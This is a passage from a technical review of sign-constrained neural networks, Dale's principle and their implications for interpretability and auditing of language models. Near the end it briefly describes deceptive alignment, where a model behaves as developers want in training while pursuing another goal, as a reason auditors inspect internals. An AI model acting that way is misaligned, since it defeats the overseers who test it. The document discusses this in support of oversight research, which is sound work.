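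Duplicates also take up hidden units. Wang and colleagues point out that Dale's principle limits the available patterns of connections when the number of hidden units is fixed, so a network without spare units can't simply copy the ones it would otherwise have learned. A penalty on squared activity would discourage copying too, since two copies add 2h² to the penalty and a single unit adds only h². Training would then favor units that are useful with a single sign. But such a unit can still have several meanings, and Whittington and colleagues' corrected theorem, which assumes linear units, doesn't settle whether it would.

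Wang and colleagues found that the Dale constraint reduced forgetting when networks learned tasks in sequence, which supports part of this reply. They conclude that Dale's principle can be a useful inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. They also note that fixing each unit's sign in advance has often made training harder and less stable. Their results show that the constraint changes what a network learns, but they did not measure whether its units have fewer meanings.

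In a direct test, researchers could convert an ordinary trained network into a Dale network by duplicating its units, train a second Dale network of the same width on the same task, and compare how many meanings the units have in each. An auditor who receives a finished Dale network can more simply look for pairs of units with identical incoming weights and biases, which would suggest that the developer added the signs after training.

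## How well do sign-constrained networks train and perform?

Training may not find the right function even when a sign-constrained network could compute it. Networks often learn slowly and end up less accurate when researchers simply ban negative weights or give each unit a fixed sign. Much of the trouble arises as signals pass through many layers that can only add.

### Layers that can only add

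Take a layer of two units with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), ignore the biases, and suppose that both units are always active. If both inputs rise by 1, both outputs rise by 3. If the first input rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the first output rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The layer triples any change that the inputs share and leaves the difference between them as it was. Ten such layers multiply a shared change by 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and still leave the difference alone. Together they act like one layer with the weights

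(29,525, 29,524) and (29,524, 29,525)

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) now produce outputs that differ by about one part in 30,000. These weights are close to a rank-one matrix, which computes every output from a single number, here the sum of the inputs.

Changing one sign prevents this rank collapse. With weights (2, −1) and (1, 2), each layer multiplies the size of a change in the inputs by √5, whatever its direction, so the difference grows as fast as the sum.

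Products of positive matrices generally approach rank one, as long as the weights in each layer are not too unequal. This happens faster in wide layers. In a layer of 1,000 units with random weights between 0 and 1, a change shared by all inputs grows about 500-fold, while changes that leave the inputs' total the same grow at most about 18-fold. Zero weights can slow or stop the approach to rank one, for example when each unit passes on just one input, so that no inputs are mixed.

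Training suffers because the error signal travels back through the same weights. If one output of the ten-layer network should rise and the other should fall, the signal reaches the first layer's units at its original size. A signal to raise both outputs triples in each of the nine layers it passes back through, so it arrives 3⁹ = 19,683 times larger. Training steps small enough to remain stable with the larger signal make almost no progress on the smaller one. The network can quickly learn the right overall level for its outputs, but it learns very slowly to tell inputs apart.

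Some attribution methods create the same problem in ordinary networks. They trace a score back from the output to the input and pass on only the positive contributions, so each layer acts as a nonnegative matrix. The maps of important pixels for "cat" and "dog" then come out nearly the same. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that several methods, including some of this kind, gave explanations that did not depend on the weights of later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, proposed in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. In a nonnegative-weight network, even the ordinary gradient is a product of nonnegative matrices. If such a network is deep, an auditor who asks why it chose "cat" over "dog" might get almost the same map for both.

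### Better starting points for nonnegative weights

Training usually begins with random positive and negative weights, so that a unit's weighted sum averages about zero. Nonnegative weights can't do this. If a unit has 500 inputs that average 1 and weights that average 0.1, its sum averages 50, and in the next layer the sums average 2,500. Weights that average 1/500 stop the growth, but then every unit computes roughly the average of its inputs, so all the units output nearly the same number. With exponentially distributed weights and inputs of 1, the sums vary by only about 4% from unit to unit.

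In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) choose the average and spread of the starting weights together and use the biases to offset the positive average. Networks initialised this way learned faster and did better on new data. They could also be trained without skip connections, which researchers had commonly thought necessary.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Suppose every layer in the example has a skip connection and weights a tenth as large. A shared change then grows by a factor of 1.3 per layer and a difference by a factor of 1.1. After ten layers, the shared change has grown about five times as much as the difference, instead of 59,049 times as much. Neither remedy breaks the monotonicity guarantee, since a skip connection acts like a weight of 1.

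But a better starting point can't help if the task requires subtraction. In *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025) trained networks of spiking units, which communicate through brief pulses, to locate a sound from the difference in when it reaches each ear. Networks with only excitatory units were roughly 30% less accurate than networks that balanced excitation and inhibition. Networks with only inhibitory units performed at chance because no pulses got through.

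Inhibition mattered only in the connections from the input units to the hidden units. Networks whose hidden units were all excitatory did as well as balanced ones, while networks whose input units were all excitatory did significantly worse. This resembles the designs with an unconstrained first layer and nonnegative weights afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues analysed a network without sign constraints and found that it subtracts pairs of signals to find the point where they roughly cancel, which an all-excitatory network can't do. They had first suspected that it detected coinciding pulses, because accuracy rose when they shortened the time over which its hidden units add up their inputs, but closer analysis ruled that out.

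### Why simple Dale networks train badly

Dale networks can subtract, but the simplest ones also train badly. Li and colleagues compared standard recurrent networks with Dale networks that had fixed excitatory and inhibitory units, using four tasks:

- adding two marked numbers in a sequence (10 units)
- recognising handwritten digits one row at a time (three layers of 100 units)
- predicting the next word in newspaper text (three layers of 500 units)
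- recognising an object from an image shown only at the start (1,000 units).

The Dale networks did worse on all four, and their results varied more from run to run. On the digits, the gap was 2.3 percentage points.

Li and colleagues trace most of the gap to the starting weights. All the weights leaving a unit have the same sign, so their average isn't zero. The weight matrix is therefore a rank-one matrix of these averages plus a random remainder. Researchers often try to keep recurrent networks stable by limiting the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how signals grow over many passes, but the eigenvalues may not reflect the rank-one part. For example, the matrix with rows (5, −5) and (5, −5) turns (1, −1) into (10, 10), a tenfold increase, and a second pass turns that into (0, 0). Both of its eigenvalues are zero, but its singular values, which describe the stretching in a single pass,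 are 10 and 0.

To separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the sign constraint, Li and colleagues swapped singular values between standard and Dale networks before training. On the digits, this changed the error by about 1.5 points for standard networks and 2 points for Dale networks. Enforcing the signs during training changed it by about 0.7 points for standard networks and 1 point for Dale networks. The estimates for Dale networks are uncertain by about a point either way, but they suggest that much of these networks' extra error comes from poor starting weights.

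Li and colleagues also found a score that predicts how well a Dale network will learn before training begins. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all N singular values, the score is

H = −(1/log N) × sum of pᵢ log pᵢ

The score is 1 when the singular values are equal and close to 0 when one dominates. A layer whose weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values of 3 and 1, so it scores 0.81. The product of ten such layers scores 0.0003, while the version with one negative weight scores 1.

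Dale networks with higher starting scores generally made fewer errors. Scores were higher in larger networks and in those with more equal numbers of excitatory and inhibitory units. Some small balanced networks outperformed larger ones with few inhibitory units. Many Dale networks use the cortex's 4-to-1 ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells, which may therefore be a poor choice for a designer who cares more about performance than biology.

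### Subtracting the average

The remedy is to cancel the rank-one part with inhibition. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues did this for feedforward networks in *Learning to live with Dale's principle* (2020) by adding separate inhibitory units. They chose the starting weights so that inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory activity, much as normalisation layers do in ordinary networks.

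Li and colleagues extended the design to recurrent networks, using the weight matrix W = W_EE − W_EI W_IE. At the start of training, every inhibitory unit computes the average of the layer's excitatory sums, and together the inhibitory units subtract this average from each sum. In the two-unit example, the average of the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so an equal change in both inputs cancels, but a change in the difference between them still has an effect. In a layer of 500 units, the subtraction removes one direction and leaves up to 499.

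Cornford and colleagues also had to correct the training steps. In a layer with 100 excitatory units and one inhibitory unit, changing one weight into the inhibitory unit can alter 100 entries of W, while changing a direct excitatory weight alters only one. Steps of the same size can therefore have very different effects. The researchers rescaled the updates to the inhibitory parameters using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect the network's output. With both changes, the networks learned as well as standard ones.

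Li and colleagues' recurrent versions also learned as well as standard networks on their four tasks, and they learned well on the digits even with a single inhibitory unit. Wang and colleagues argue that Dale's principle can benefit recurrent networks.

Subtracting the average makes the network harder to audit. The entries of W can have either sign, so the total effect of one excitatory unit on another can be negative once the path through the inhibitory units is included. In that case, an auditor who read only the direct connections would get the sign wrong. The inhibitory units also all start out computing the same average, and Li and colleagues do not test whether training gives them separate meanings.

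### Dale networks as copies of other networks

Duplicating units turns a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent Dale network, but can double its width. Haber and Schneidman, in *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks*, tested how closely a Dale network can match an unconstrained one of the same width. In a network of 15 units where each connection can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, only about one in 10³² of the possible arrangements obeys Dale's principle.

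They generated 2,000 random unconstrained networks of ten spiking units and trained a Dale network of the same size to copy each one's response to one stimulus. A random half of the units in each Dale network were excitatory. On average, an observer would need about 2,000 time steps of activity to tell the copy from the original. When a single Dale network had to match the responses to 30 stimuli, about 200 steps (four seconds of simulated activity) were enough. The remaining difference between copy and original was about as large as the effect of randomly changing the original's weights by 25%.

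Copies without the sign constraint still matched the originals more closely. In the test with one stimulus, they were about 17 times closer, by a measure of how much two distributions of activity differ.

Haber and Schneidman also copied networks of 100 units with continuous activity. Across 1,000 stimuli, the activity of the Dale networks had a correlation of about 99% with that of the originals. However, this model has no ReLU, so its firing rates can be negative. A unit with positive outgoing weights can therefore inhibit others when its rate is negative.

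Random Dale networks were less sensitive than random unconstrained networks to small changes in their weights for 98% of stimuli, but more sensitive to changes in their biases for 84%. This suggested that Dale networks might learn well by adjusting whole units instead of individual connections. Haber and Schneidman tried this by adjusting three numbers per unit: a bias, a factor that scales all its incoming weights and a factor that scales all its outgoing weights. A ten-unit network then has 30 numbers to adjust instead of 90 weights.

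Learning this way was less accurate than adjusting every weight, but it worked better in Dale networks than in unconstrained ones. It might make training easier to inspect, since an auditor who had the starting weights could describe every change with only 30 numbers. Haber and Schneidman did not test whether it does, and they note that their networks were small and densely connected.

### Removing nine connections in ten

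A result from Balwani, Wang and colleagues (2025) seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result on the same digit task. In *Constructing Biologically Constrained RNNs via Dale's Backprop and Topologically-Informed Pruning*, they trained recurrent Dale networks with 102 excitatory and 26 inhibitory units. They kept the signs fixed by projection, as Li and colleagues did, but their networks performed as well as unconstrained ones on the digit task and on two simpler tasks: remembering the sign of the latest pulse and reproducing two waves.

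The difference may arise because Li and colleagues constrained the input and output weights as well as the recurrent ones, while Balwani and colleagues constrained only the recurrent weights. The activation function may also matter. Li and colleagues used ReLU, whose output has no upper limit, whereas Balwani and colleagues' method also works with functions such as tanh, whose output never exceeds 1.

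With Balwani and colleagues' starting weights, the recurrent input to each unit averages about 3.4 if every unit outputs 1. Under ReLU, this shared activity could more than triple at every step, while tanh would limit it. Balwani and colleagues also tested a method that passes the weights through a ReLU and can't be used with tanh. It learned more slowly and less well, especially on the digits, and they suspect exploding gradients were partly responsible.

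Balwani and colleagues argue that Dale's principle need not slow training if the best weights already have the required signs. Their proof relies on a false lemma, that training never leaves the region with the correct signs if it starts there. Suppose a unit is trained to make w₁ + w₂ equal 2, with error ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The weights (1, 1) are a solution with positive signs. From (1, 9), a training step of the size used in the theorem subtracts 4 from each weight and gives (−3, 5). An unconstrained unit would now have zero error. In the Dale version, projection resets the negative weight to 0, which gives (0, 5), so training needs more steps.

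The pruning result may be more useful for interpretability. After training, Balwani and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the recurrent connections, with each connection's chance of survival proportional to the size of its weight. They then retrained the rest for about half the original training time. The networks approached their original performance, and did so faster than networks pruned without regard to weight size. About 1,600 of the 16,384 recurrent connections remained, each with a known sign. Gao and colleagues' work on sparse language models suggests that having fewer connections could make circuits easier to trace, but Balwani and colleagues did not try to trace any.

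### On/off pairs and Tiny ImageNet

Abel and Ullman report that their networks, which obey Dale's principle, outperform ordinary ones. They replace each hidden unit with a small circuit that receives two nonnegative inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each input excites its own output channel and suppresses the other through an inhibitory unit. Their experiments set the threshold to zero, which makes the two channels an on/off pair for the difference x₁ − x₂.

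All the connections between layers are excitatory, so subtraction happens only inside the circuits. If h lists the activations of the previous layer, and the nonnegative matrices A and B hold the weights leading to x₁ and x₂, then

x₁ − x₂ = Ah − Bh = (A − B)h

The entries of A − B can have either sign. If A and B start with similar averages, the averages cancel in the subtraction, so the design itself helps prevent rank collapse.

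The error signals also come in on/off pairs, with one feedback stream carrying signals to increase weights and the other carrying signals to decrease them. Each weight changes in proportion to its input multiplied by the difference between the two signals. Abel and Ullman prove that this gives the same updates as backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, if the feedback weights match the forward weights. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their rule reached 56.48% accuracy, compared with 56.43% for ordinary backpropagation on the same network. Accuracy fell to 41.7% when the forward and feedback weights started out unrelated.

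The hardest test was Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The networks for this test had five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The networks for the other tests had two fully connected layers.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, twice as wide | On/off network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.67 | 97.78 | 97.80 |
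| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 87.89 | 88.08 | 88.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.06 | 55.51 | 56.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35.58 | 37.10 | 42.31 |

The wider network is a fairer comparison for the on/off network than the ordinary one is, because it has about as many convolution weights. Based on the layer sizes for Tiny ImageNet, the wider and on/off networks have about 9.0 million each, while the ordinary network has about 2.3 million. The on/off network scores 5.2 points higher than the wider one.

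Computation is harder to compare because Abel and Ullman give no run times or operation counts, though the two larger networks do about the same number of multiplications in their convolutions when classifying an image. Abel and Ullman's full model also has two feedback streams with their own weights, which bring the total to about 27 million weights. However, only the difference A − B affects the output, so someone who didn't need to obey Dale's principle could merge the two matrices after training and keep about 4.5 million signed weights.

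It is unclear whether the sign constraint caused the improvement. The on/off pairs could have caused it instead, because they pass both positive and negative sums to the next layer, whereas an ordinary ReLU unit discards negative ones. Abel and Ullman did not train a network that had the same pairs but no sign constraint. Such a network could compute the same functions, since A − B can be any matrix, so the constraint could help only by changing how the network trains.

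They did look at what some of the channels respond to. In one pair, the channels respond to opposite edges of objects, and in another, one responds mainly to objects and the other to backgrounds. They conclude that paired channels are complementary instead of redundant, but this follows largely from the design, because the two channels compute the same difference with opposite signs. A pair could still mix several unrelated features, and the paper shows only two examples.

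### The measured costs

The gaps below are differences in accuracy unless stated otherwise. The figures for nonnegative activations and malware are from the experiments described earlier.

| Constraint | Study | Task and largest network or dataset | Gap to the unconstrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative activations, final output only | Nonnegative contrastive learning | Photographs in 100 classes | 0.7 points better |
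| Nonnegative weights | Fleshman and colleagues | Malware detection from raw bytes | 4.7 points worse |
| Excitatory units only | Ghosh and colleagues | Locating sounds, one hidden layer | Roughly 30% worse than balanced Dale networks |
| Dale, fixed signs | Li and colleagues | Four tasks, up to three layers of 500 units | 2.3 points worse on digits, also worse on the rest |
| Dale, inhibition subtracts the average | Li and colleagues | The same four tasks | About equal |
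| Dale, recurrent weights only | Balwani and colleagues | Three tasks, 128 units | About equal |
| Dale, copying another network | Haber and Schneidman | Matching activity, 100 units | About 99% correlation with the original |
| Dale, on/off pairs | Abel and Ullman | Tiny ImageNet, 9.0 million convolution weights | 5.2 points better than the wider network |

Networks that can't subtract lose the most performance, both because of rank collapse and because there are functions they can't compute. Better starting weights may help with the first problem, but no amount of training can fix the second. The Dale networks that match or beat their baselines can all subtract, so they aren't guaranteed to be monotone. Their good performance therefore does not show that a network an auditor can prove monotone would do as well.

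All of these networks are small. Abel and Ullman's network has about a thirtieth as many convolution weights as Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, has parameters. The only language task in the table is next-word prediction, for which Li and colleagues used recurrent networks.

It is hard to predict how sign-constrained networks would perform at a larger scale. Li and colleagues found that simple Dale networks learned better as they got wider, but rank collapse in nonnegative layers gets worse with depth, and large models are both wide and deep. On/off pairs might also have less of an advantage over a stronger baseline. The wider ordinary network reached only 37.1% on Tiny ImageNet, and its training may have been short (the on/off network had 25 passes through the data).

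## Could a large language model be built with sign constraints?

None of the networks in the previous table is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an embedding, a set of numbers the model has learned for that token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Each part takes a normalized copy of the list as input and adds its output to the original. After the last layer, output weights turn the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

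A designer could constrain the signs in any of these parts. Arithmetic alone shows that the constraint would make no difference in several of them.

### The residual stream

Requiring every number in the residual stream to be nonnegative would change nothing in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in interpretability research. The model uses layer norm, which subtracts a list's average from every entry and then divides by the spread. The lists (3, −1) and (103, 99) average 1 and 101, so the subtraction turns both into (2, −2). We can therefore add a constant to every entry of every embedding, large enough to keep the whole stream above zero for every possible text, and each layer will still receive the same numbers as before. GPT-2 small also uses its embeddings as output weights, but there the constant adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax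 output.

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by the square root of its average square and doesn't subtract the average. All four language models that Nalagatla studies in *Bag of Dims* use it. RMSNorm turns (3, −1) into (1.34, −0.45). Adding 100 to both entries makes them positive, but RMSNorm then turns (103, 99) into (1.02, 0.98), which leaves little difference between them. A nonnegative stream would therefore be a real restriction in these models.

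A stricter rule would forbid layers from adding negative numbers to the stream. A layer could then no longer remove what an earlier layer had added, but it could still outweigh it by adding larger numbers elsewhere. Suppose the stream holds the list (3, 1), which layer norm turns into (1, −1). If a layer adds 4 to the second entry, the list becomes (3, 5), and layer norm gives (−1, 1). The first entry has fallen from 1 to −1 without any negative weights. RMSNorm would also lower it, from 1.34 to 0.73.

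A transformer with normalization is therefore not guaranteed to be monotone even if all its weights are nonnegative, and an auditor can't use the two-corner method on it. Removing normalization would create another problem, because normalization keeps each layer's inputs at a manageable size. Zimmermann and Loho had to start their nonnegative networks with small weights, and keep shrinking them during training, to stop activations from exploding.

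### Attention

An attention layer contains several heads. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The model computes them afresh for every text, so they are more like activations than like the weights it learns. The head's output is

O(a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + …)

where a₁ and a₂ are attention weights, x₁ and x₂ are the normalized lists at two positions, and V and O are learned matrices, called the value and output matrices.

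Attention weights in ordinary transformers are already nonnegative, but the value and output matrices can contain negative numbers, so a head can subtract what it reads. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for this reason, nonnegativity constrains attention only weakly in these models.

Positive weights aren't enough to make attention monotone, because the weights must sum to 1, so raising one lowers others. If two positions have values of 10 and 2 and equal weights, the output is 6. If the second position's score rises until its weight is 3/4, the output falls to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, although all the values and weights are positive.

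To compute a score, the head multiplies the entries of a query, taken from the current position, by the matching entries of a key, taken from the other position, and adds up the products. Queries and keys could be nonnegative without changing the attention weights, as long as they were twice as long. For a query entry q, a key entry k and a constant c larger than the size of either,

(c + q)(c + k) + (c − q)(c − k) = 2qk + 2c²

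All four factors on the left are positive. Halving the scores removes the factor of 2. The extra 2c² is the same for every position, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that softmax doesn't change when every score in a row rises by the same amount.

An attention head with nonnegative value and output matrices (V and O) could not subtract unless the residual stream represented each number as an on/off pair of channels, where the number is the first channel minus the second. A nonnegative matrix can swap the channels, turning (5, 0), which stands for 5, into (0, 5), which stands for −5. Adding this to the original gives (5, 5), which stands for 0. But a later feedforward unit that responds to the difference between the channels still needs a negative weight to subtract one from the other.

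### Feedforward layers and output weights

Many recent models have gated hidden units in their feedforward layers. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. As Nalagatla explains, the sign of the unit's activation is the product of the two sums' signs, so two negative sums give a positive activation.

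Nonnegative weights don't make a unit that multiplies two factors monotone if its inputs can be negative. For example, when one factor is −3 and the other rises from 1 to 2, the activation falls from −3 to −6. If the inputs are also nonnegative and there are no biases, the activation can't fall when an input rises. But then neither factor can be negative, and no input can switch off a unit that another input has switched on.

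As in the networks discussed earlier, duplicating hidden units gives every unit a single outgoing sign without changing what the model computes. But in a model with RMSNorm, these signs are partly arbitrary. We can flip the sign of one entry of the residual stream, along with every weight that writes to it or reads from it, and the model's predictions stay the same. If a unit has outgoing weights of 2 and −3, flipping the entry that receives the −3 changes the weights to 2 and 3. Labels such as "excitatory" would be less arbitrary if the stream were nonnegative.

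Nonnegative output weights cost nothing, because adding the same numbers to every token's output weights has no effect after softmax.

Negative activations also limit the tools that researchers can use. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) looks for concepts by factorizing a transformer's activations. Ordinary nonnegative matrix factorization doesn't work because GELU can output negative numbers. The paper instead uses a variant that accepts negative data and builds each part as a weighted average of data points. Researchers would not need this workaround for a model with nonnegative activations.

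### Heads that lower a word's score

Current language models do use negative contributions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John visiting a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's prediction. Some of them attend to "Mary" and raise its score, but two others, called Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to it and lower its score. When the researchers passed names through these two heads' value and output matrices and reversed the sign of the result, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

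Another group, the S-Inhibition Heads, makes the name-moving heads attend less to "John". This doesn't require negative attention weights, because the weights add up to 1, so attending less to "John" means attending more to the rest of the sentence.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of the two negative heads does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head did except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

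Such heads make it harder to measure what other heads contribute. Suppose one head adds 5 to a word's score and a later head subtracts 2 in response. Deleting the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the three heads that raise the correct name's score in the Mary and John task, later heads compensated for part of the loss, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of that compensation. An attribution method that looks only for positive contributions could miss the negative heads.

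If V and O were nonnegative, a head could still suppress "love" by raising the scores of all other tokens, because only the differences between scores matter. But it would need to raise a different set of tokens for each word it suppressed. When V and O can have negative entries, a single head can suppress almost any word in the vocabulary.

### Concepts in patterns of signs

The signs in the residual stream carry much of what a model needs to predict the next token. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every number in the final residual stream of four language models with 1 or −1, according to its sign. The expected token was still among the top five predictions 56–94% of the time, depending on the model. When they shuffled the signs among the entries, this fell to 0%. In the earlier version of the paper, the full numbers scored almost exactly 100%,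 so the test seems to measure agreement with the original model, not with real text.

The researchers described a concept, such as animals, by the entries whose signs best distinguish its words from the rest of the vocabulary. Flipping those signs while the model ran lowered the scores of the concept's words by 5 to 22 points on average, while flipping random entries barely changed them. The effect appeared only when they flipped at least 200 to 500 entries at once.

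This doesn't show that a language model needs negative numbers, because a nonnegative stream could carry the same information in whether each entry is above or below its average. Nalagatla measures signs this way in one of the earlier experiments. The result also doesn't make individual signs readable, because concepts share entries and a negative entry is not evidence against anything in particular. The entries that reveal a concept hardly overlap with those that matter for making the model write about it, so an auditor who can detect a concept doesn't necessarily know how to control it.

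### Letting attention weights be negative

Some researchers have removed a sign constraint instead of adding one. Ye, Dong and colleagues argue that ordinary attention gives too much weight to irrelevant text, partly because softmax weights are all positive. In *Differential Transformer* (2024), each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

a = softmax(s₁) − λ softmax(s₂)

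If the two sets are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) and λ is 0.5, the result is (0.8, −0.3). These models outperformed ordinary transformers at various model sizes and amounts of training text.

Two ordinary heads can do the same subtraction if they share a value matrix and the second head's output matrix is −λ times the first's. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that differential attention without its normalization step is a special case of mixing heads after softmax. Signed attention might therefore help by saving parameters or making training easier, rather than by letting the model compute new functions. *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes another version, Cog Attention, in which one head can copy some tokens and delete others at the same time.

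Researchers disagree about why subtraction helps. According to Skianis and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kong, Jang and Kwak attributes the gains to negative weights and less duplication among heads, not to noise removal. *NDT* (2026) suggests that the two sets of weights specialize in different things, and adds them instead of subtracting. In *Differential Transformer V2* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues revise the design for large commercial models. They now subtract heads that share keys and values, a choice they describe as crucial to performance.

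Skianis and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using a Backpack language model. A Backpack gives each token several fixed lists of numbers, called senses, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the senses in the text so far. An auditor can calculate exactly how much each sense contributes to a prediction. Softmax normally produces the weights, so the model can ignore a sense but can't subtract it. The table compares softmax with other ways of computing the weights, in models of about 70 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

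| Model | Negative weights allowed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | No | 21.09 |
| Differential transformer | Yes | 21.00 |
| Backpack, softmax | No | 24.60 |
| Backpack, two softmax maps added | No | 24.30 |
| Backpack, two softmax maps subtracted | Yes | 23.52 |
| Backpack, Cog Attention | Yes | 24.72 |
| Backpack, unconstrained weights | Yes | 26.67 |

Negative attention weights made almost no difference in the ordinary transformer, which fits the argument that V and O already allow subtraction. They helped the Backpack, whose senses are fixed before the context is known. Adding the two maps brought only 28% of the improvement, so most of it came from subtracting. But the unconstrained Backpack did worst of all, so allowing negative weights is not enough by itself. The improvement from subtraction shrank as the models grew, from 4.4% at 70 million parameters to 2.5%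 at 350 million.

The signed Backpack is no harder to audit, because its predictions are still sums of exact contributions. In a sentence about finance, it gives the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50, while the softmax version gives it 0.06. With 64 senses per word, 37 of them tracked human judgements of word similarity, compared with 8 in the softmax version. Skianis and colleagues conclude that interpretability never required non-negative weights. The "bank" example is not typical, though. When they set the negative weights to zero, predictions worsened slightly less after words with many meanings than after words with only one.

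### Language models trained with sign constraints

No language model of any size seems to combine a modern design with nonnegative weights throughout, and nobody seems to have trained a transformer with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. Existing models with sign constraints are either very simple or only partly constrained.

*Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) describes a model made of a single nonnegative matrix. For each possible next word, the model adds up the entries for the word combinations present in the preceding text, then divides that total by the sum of the totals for all words to get a probability. Each entry can be read as support for a word, but the model has no hidden units to interpret.

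In *How much complexity does an RNN architecture need to learn syntax-sensitive dependencies?*, Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent Dale network with 1.4 million parameters on text from Wikipedia. One fifth of its units were inhibitory. Its perplexity was 76.67, compared with 76.88 without the sign constraint, so the constraint did not worsen its predictions. An LSTM with four times as many parameters reached 52.73. The constraint covered only the recurrent weights, and the units used tanh, so their activations could be negative. The researchers tested how well the network handled grammar but not whether its units were easier to understand.

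Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, come closest to a sign-constrained transformer. They started from T5-small, a pretrained model with about 60 million parameters, and replaced each feedforward layer with

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

Here h is the list of numbers the layer receives, A measures it along directions chosen in advance, g is a small network with nonnegative weights, and A⁺ converts the result back. Within this layer, an increase along one of the chosen directions can't cause a decrease along another. But A and A⁺ can contain negative numbers, and attention and normalization are unconstrained, so the whole model is not monotone.

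After both models had trained on summarizing news articles, the constrained one had a higher loss than the ordinary one (2.54 compared with 2.21). Its summaries were nearly as good. They scored 24.2 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 25.0 for the ordinary model, and the difference was within the margin of error. The constrained model was also much harder to disrupt. An attack that replaced up to five tokens succeeded on 19% of articles, compared with 63% for the ordinary model.

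That attack uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint works partly by weakening those gradients. If so, an attack that doesn't use gradients might still succeed. They also tried an attack that adds the same few tokens to every text, but it barely affected any of the models. They offer no guarantees about the model's outputs and did not measure whether its units were easier to interpret.

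### What only training would show

Tests on existing models can't show how much a sign constraint would worsen performance. When Skianis and colleagues set the negative weights in their trained Backpack to zero, its perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. But a Backpack trained without negative weights reaches 24.6, because the rest of the model adapts during training. Deleting the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, or flipping signs in its residual stream, would be similarly misleading.

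Training a sign-constrained transformer would also show whether rank collapse is a serious problem. Transformers already have versions of two remedies that helped smaller networks, because the residual stream is a series of skip connections and layer norm subtracts an average. Nobody seems to have tested whether these remedies are enough when the weights are nonnegative.

Researchers could also run the test suggested earlier on transformers, comparing a model trained under Dale's principle with an ordinary one converted by duplicating its units. The first model would need ReLU feedforward units, a nonnegative residual stream and a fixed outgoing sign for every feedforward unit. Researchers could measure each model's loss and the share of its weights whose role a short description predicts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports shares of 15% and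 9.6% for two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense ones. If the share were no higher in the model trained under the constraint than in the converted one, training with fixed signs would not have made the weights easier to explain.

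## Would other ways of making models readable serve an auditor better?

A developer has to impose a sign constraint before or during training, but an auditor usually receives a finished model trained without one. The auditor still has a reason to examine the model's internals. Barez and colleagues point out that tests of behaviour can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing a different goal. Any evidence against a model that passes the tests this way has to come from its internals.

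A useful method would cover the whole model, accurately describe what it computes, require a manageable amount of resources and help the auditor find flaws. Some methods separate positive and negative contributions after training. Others constrain something other than sign, such as how many weights a model may use.

### Splitting a trained network in two

Zimmermann and Loho's g − h split needs no retraining. It writes each weight matrix as W = W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ holds the sizes of the negative ones. Two lists of numbers, p and q, then pass through the network side by side, and their difference is always the original activation. Each layer computes

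u = W⁺p + W⁻q

v = W⁻p + W⁺q

new p = max(u, v)

new q = v

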